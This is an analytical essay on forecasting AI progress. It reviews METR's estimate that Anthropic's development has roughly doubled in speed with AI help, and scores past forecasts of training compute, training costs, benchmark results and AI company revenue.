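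| Basis of the estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Range across METR's other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's own estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7× |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from newer models that Anthropic had not released. It completed training runs for three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Unreleased models may also help explain why the public index showed no clear second acceleration in 2026. thezvi points out that the public models alone can be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but that this reading is much harder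 to defend once the internal models are included.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would inflate the company's apparent speedup, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case adding those models would distort the comparison. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right, so 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

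METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. This answers Todd's concern in the spring that the jump with Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Steady growth in compute can still account for a large part of steady progress, but something else must change for the rate of progress to change.

The split between compute and methods shows how large that change would have to be. Suppose Anthropic's effective compute had been growing 30x a year, with 5x from compute and 6x from better methods. If its scores then rose 1.9 times as fast while compute still grew 5x, methods would have to improve about 130-fold a year. A speedup of 1.4 would require a 23-fold improvement, and one of 1.1 about eightfold. These figures are only illustrative because they apply an industry-wide average to one company.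 But 130-fold is extreme enough to suggest that some of the measured speedup comes from something other than better methods, such as an unusually slow period beforehand or training aimed at the skills the index measures.

METR thinks the estimate may be too high, partly because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been abnormally low, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary. But the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

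### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as estimated, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the company would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025. Researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. It could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

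Individual workers' reports point in the same direction. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an experiment that needs a week on scarce chips still takes a week, even if an agent writes the code quickly.

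Code output has a similar problem. Anthropic found that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated their productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate what the eightfold rise meant for a researcher's total output, and in all of them the gain from coding agents was more than twofold. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

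In reply to METR's report, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argued that growing inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on compute doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the growth of training compute, and research also uses people, experiments and computing time for AI agents. Before it saw the data, METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because it expected diminishing returns and thought other inputs would have to grow a great deal to overcome them.

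But those inputs could explain an acceleration only if they grew faster than before. The two accounts also overlap. The company uses compute to run agents, so a sharp rise in their use could be both a larger input and a contribution from AI. A forecaster needs to know which inputs grew and how quickly, because a company can keep adding agents only while it has chips to run them on.

Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how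 to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

The secrecy matters most for forecasts of the next year. METR saw no significant bottleneck in methods, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in the result. There is better evidence for the speedup than for its causes, and the size of the speedup remains uncertain. Forecasters should no longer assume that methods improve at a fixed rate, but the evidence is too weak to supply a new rate.

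### Few models have both measurements

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record for 62 selected AI systems up to August 12, 2026, and found both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven. That leaves few data points for plotting compute against scores across frontier models, which would be the simplest way to connect the two.

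| Type of system | In the sample | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Costa selected the systems for this analysis rather than attempting a complete list, so the proportions may not hold for all models. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate, so the comparison leaves out the most recent progress. The gaps depend on which companies disclose compute and when, so filling them with average values would make the forecast reflect those disclosure choices.

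More scores from the same source would help less than it seems. METR's horizon test supplied 52 of the 71 benchmark results and other substantive measurements in Costa's record. Those results share tasks and methods, so one error can affect many of them. Results also vary between versions of the test. Across seven models tested on both versions, a doubling of the horizon in version 1.0 corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times in version 1.1.

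Costa warns against reading the smooth line that the seven overlapping systems would form as the effect of compute. Later models had more compute, but they also had better methods, different data and more computing time for each answer. Separating these influences requires groups of models that differ in only one of them. Researchers have openly trained such groups at small scale, but none of the open-weight systems in Costa's sample has a METR horizon to compare with its compute.

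## How published forecasts have scored

The public record has gaps, but enough forecasts of compute and benchmark scores have reached their target dates for a rough check. Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores, while their compute forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

### How to score a forecast

A forecasting question needs a resolution rule that states in advance what evidence will settle it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* covers training runs of at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 and relies on developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates. GPT-6 Astra may already have passed that level, but OpenAI has not published a total, so the question could stay open after the event has happened. Other questions are never answered. In January 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus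 annulled a question about a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, to which users had given a 90% chance of "yes" (Metaculus, 2024).

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If the true probability of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

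(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters gain nothing by overstating or understating their confidence. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove.

In a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Some questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The table scores the median answers, which Epoch AI published.

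| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating? | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although the median forecast was on the right side of 50% for two of the three questions. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category.

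Forecasters often give a range for a quantity such as a benchmark score. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the result, and it should be about 80% for a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges. Overconfidence is sometimes visible before the result is known. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about how an AI system would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them.

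A small error is not impressive if the quantity was easy to predict. Analysts therefore compare a forecast with a simple rule, such as assuming no change or extending the past trend:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the simple rule)

If a score rises from 40% to 70% and a forecaster predicted 60%, the forecast is off by 10 points and the no-change rule is off by 30, so the skill is 0.67. A skill of zero means the forecaster did no better than the rule.

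### The cost of the largest training run

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. One question asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

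Two years earlier, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy had assumed a much higher figure, a $1 billion training run by 2025 (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). She used it in her biological anchors report, which estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train an AI system that would transform the economy.

Developers rarely publish training costs, so forecasts of them are scored against estimates. If a leading run cost $500 million in early 2026 and costs had been growing 3.5x a year, one at the end of 2024 cost about $140 million. Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year* lists $178 million for the only year it has resolved.

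| Forecast | Amount | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, for the end of 2024 | $35 million | 4 times too low |
| Experts in 2022, for the end of 2024 | $60 million | 2.4 times too low |
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | $1 billion | 7 times too high for the start of 2025, 2 times for the end |
| Metaculus users, for the resolved year | $128 million | 1.4 times too low |

Metaculus users came closest, but they can revise their forecasts until a question closes, so they may have known much more than the tournament's participants did in 2022.

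The tournament teams' written reasoning helps explain the low figures. One team thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another calculated that the earlier, faster trend would have required a run costing $0.2 to $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The old trend had broken, but costs were still growing at a slower rate. The superforecasters' median implies growth of about 1.8x a year from $10 million in October 2022. Growth of 3.5x a year would have given about $160 million over the same period.

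A third team expected a shortage of data to keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model. GPT-4 took about 95 days to train, and OpenAI released it less than five months after the tournament closed, so training was probably finished or well under way while the teams were still debating. By 2023, Epoch AI already put the cost of the largest training run at $60 million.

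### Errors that cancel and errors that compound

In her 2020 report, Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4×10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the two gives a run of 4×10²⁶ FLOP, 20% below the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run of that year. She had overestimated spending and underestimated compute per dollar, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

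In 2022, Cotra corrected her price figure to 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and utilization had risen from a third to about half. At the new price, the original $1 billion would have bought a training run almost eight times the size of Grok 4's, though she had also become less confident that anyone would spend that much by 2025.

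The superforecasters' medians imply a training run of 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, half the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023. They forecast 7×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, but Hadshar found that the real figure was already outside the tournament's 90% range by 2023. Part of that gap arose because the question used a chip's retail price, which excludes bulk discounts.

Errors in growth-rate forecasts compound, so they matter more over time. The table shows the doubling times in Hadshar's comparison as yearly growth, alongside recent measurements.

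| Input | Cotra, from 2025 | Superforecasters | Recent measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the costliest run | 1.3–1.4× | 1.1× | 3.5× |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Better methods | 1.2–1.4× | 1.5× | 3–6× |
| Effective compute (product) | 2.1–2.6× | 2.0× | 16–31× |

These forecasts are mostly averages over decades, so a few fast years don't refute them. The superforecasters' figure for methods also covers only image classification up to 2030. But effective compute now grows more in one year than either set of forecasts implies for two. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a check by Crox, who also found that Cotra, and Davidson in a related model, had underestimated this growth.

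Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, mainly blames Cotra's estimate of how fast methods would improve. The table supports him for the years so far. Her growth rate for spending was also far too low, but she started from $1 billion in 2025, before real spending had reached that level. At 3.5x a year, real spending would not overtake her projection until 2027. Her projection for methods had no high starting point to offset its slow growth.

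Some compute forecasts are too vague to score. In 2024, a forum writer gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips per training run would slow significantly right after GPT-5. The writer assumed that GPT-5 would use 250,000 chips and 250 MW, and that a tenfold larger GPT-6 would need 2.5 GW and might take four years to build. The construction estimate looks reasonable, since Microsoft plans to have a 2.7 GW site in mid-2028. But GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI needed only a little over 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra. Because the writer set no threshold for a significant slowdown and OpenAI has not published GPT-5's chip count, one can argue either that the slowdown happened, for a Brier score of 0.45, or that it didn't, for a score of 0.11. Edelman and Ho's 2025 argument about lead times is easier to check because it gave a growth rate, which OpenAI's spending has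 since exceeded.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned one of the first public contests to forecast benchmark scores. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. Their forecast for MMLU was about ten points too low.

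The 2022 tournament again included questions on both tests, and added questions on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, and on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
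| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad result by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the first three rows give the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, a calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions, because half the results would land in the upper half of its forecasts. Both groups were well below 50%. For the Olympiad, a yes-or-no event, the Brier scores are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, close to the worst possible score of 1.

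The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Participants were not cautious about technology in general, since they expected carbon-capture machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extrapolating the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have done very badly on AI benchmarks. The group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

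### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey's forecasts did much better on benchmarks. The survey covered RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts), SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity contests), OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and FrontierMath. The starting scores in the table include results from OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024.

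| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Skill against no change | Coverage of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 | 77% |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was barely better than assuming no progress (see the skill column). Its error was seven points, compared with 20 for Cybench, but the score rose only nine points in the year.

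The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but forecasters who answered before o3 were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The starting score also came from OpenAI, while the result came from Epoch AI, whose own best score for o3 was 18.7%.

The RE-Bench and OSWorld results are also less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, and the coverage figure may still reflect the lower number.

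Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, close to what good calibration would produce. This is weak evidence of calibration, because the hundreds of answers were scored against only five outcomes, and answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If all 421 forecasters had given the same range for Cybench, coverage on that benchmark would have been either 0% or 100%.

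Even those five are not independent, because Epoch AI finds that scores on them tend to rise together. If n questions have errors with an average correlation r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. With five questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. Sarma and colleagues accordingly describe a shortage of resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and they want independent tests of the models that influence policy.

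The participants were not typical of AI researchers or the public. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The group's median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks (only slightly on two), although people with these views might be expected to overestimate progress. Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored a little better than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

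Their largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges included it.

### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, so her forecasts for 2026 are a useful test of a skilled forecaster. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she went a little higher in case the recent, faster pace continued.

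Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and she raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November tests put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, which is 1.7 times her first median and less than half of her revised figure. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's release in September, it will be around 85 hours at the end of December, closer to her revised forecast. METR's measurements are too uncertain at this length to show which forecast was better, and its new tasks differ from the ones her forecasts were about.

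The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked experts, superforecasters and the public about several of the same measures. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including those Todd made after joining in August 2025, with results up to October 2026.

| Measure, end of 2026 | Typical panel forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
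|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours | 6 hours | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first two forecasts have already failed, even though the year isn't over, because a record score can't fall. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low even before 2026 began. The 94% comes from the corrected test. Even if a third of the original problems were unsolvable, the same performance would have scored about 63% on the version he was forecasting, twice his figure.

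Three of Todd's panel forecasts remain within his stated ranges, and both of his misses were too low. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for all leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may still prove too high. The AI 2027 scenario, which many readers considered extreme, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

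Todd thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Taking 18 months instead of six is a large error for a short-term forecast, though it matters less for planning several years ahead. The 2026 AI Digest survey covers the whole year and has not yet resolved.

### Why benchmark and revenue forecasts were too low

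Outdated baselines explain part of the error. The 2025 survey gave participants a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4x growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. On a logarithmic scale, the old baseline accounts for about half of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest. Some participants in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake with chip prices, predicting that future chips would cost more per unit of computing than chips already on sale.

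Many forecasters also didn't extend the trend. Epoch AI found that some people forecasting Cybench scores argued that the tasks seemed hard but didn't translate that into a rate of improvement. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Todd made a subtler error by thinking in percentage points, which hid the fact that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large on the logit scale as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025.

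Todd's other explanation is the speedup of 2024. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. That was sensible given the evidence at the time, but it would produce forecasts that were too low whenever the faster trend continued. The speedup can't explain all the low forecasts, though, because Steinhardt's forecasters had badly underestimated MATH scores two years before it.

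A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure shaped the forecast in the biological anchors report. The commenter argued that even with a better figure for algorithmic progress, Cotra would have adjusted other inputs to keep a respectable date. The commenter noted that she later moved her date in the same direction as general opinion, and that she attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, not to new events. Alexander replied that she had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available, and that most of her other inputs were about right. The commenter's theory is hard to test because almost any revision would fit it, whereas stale data and missing extrapolations can be seen in forecasters' written reasoning.

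Forecasters who correct for past underestimates can overshoot. After FrontierMath scores jumped from 2% to about 25%, an Epoch AI researcher predicted in May 2025 that they would clearly exceed 50% by December, and thought 75% was reasonable. Scores reached only 40.7%. He later concluded that he had given too much weight to one release and relied too heavily on the test's difficulty tiers, since models can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.
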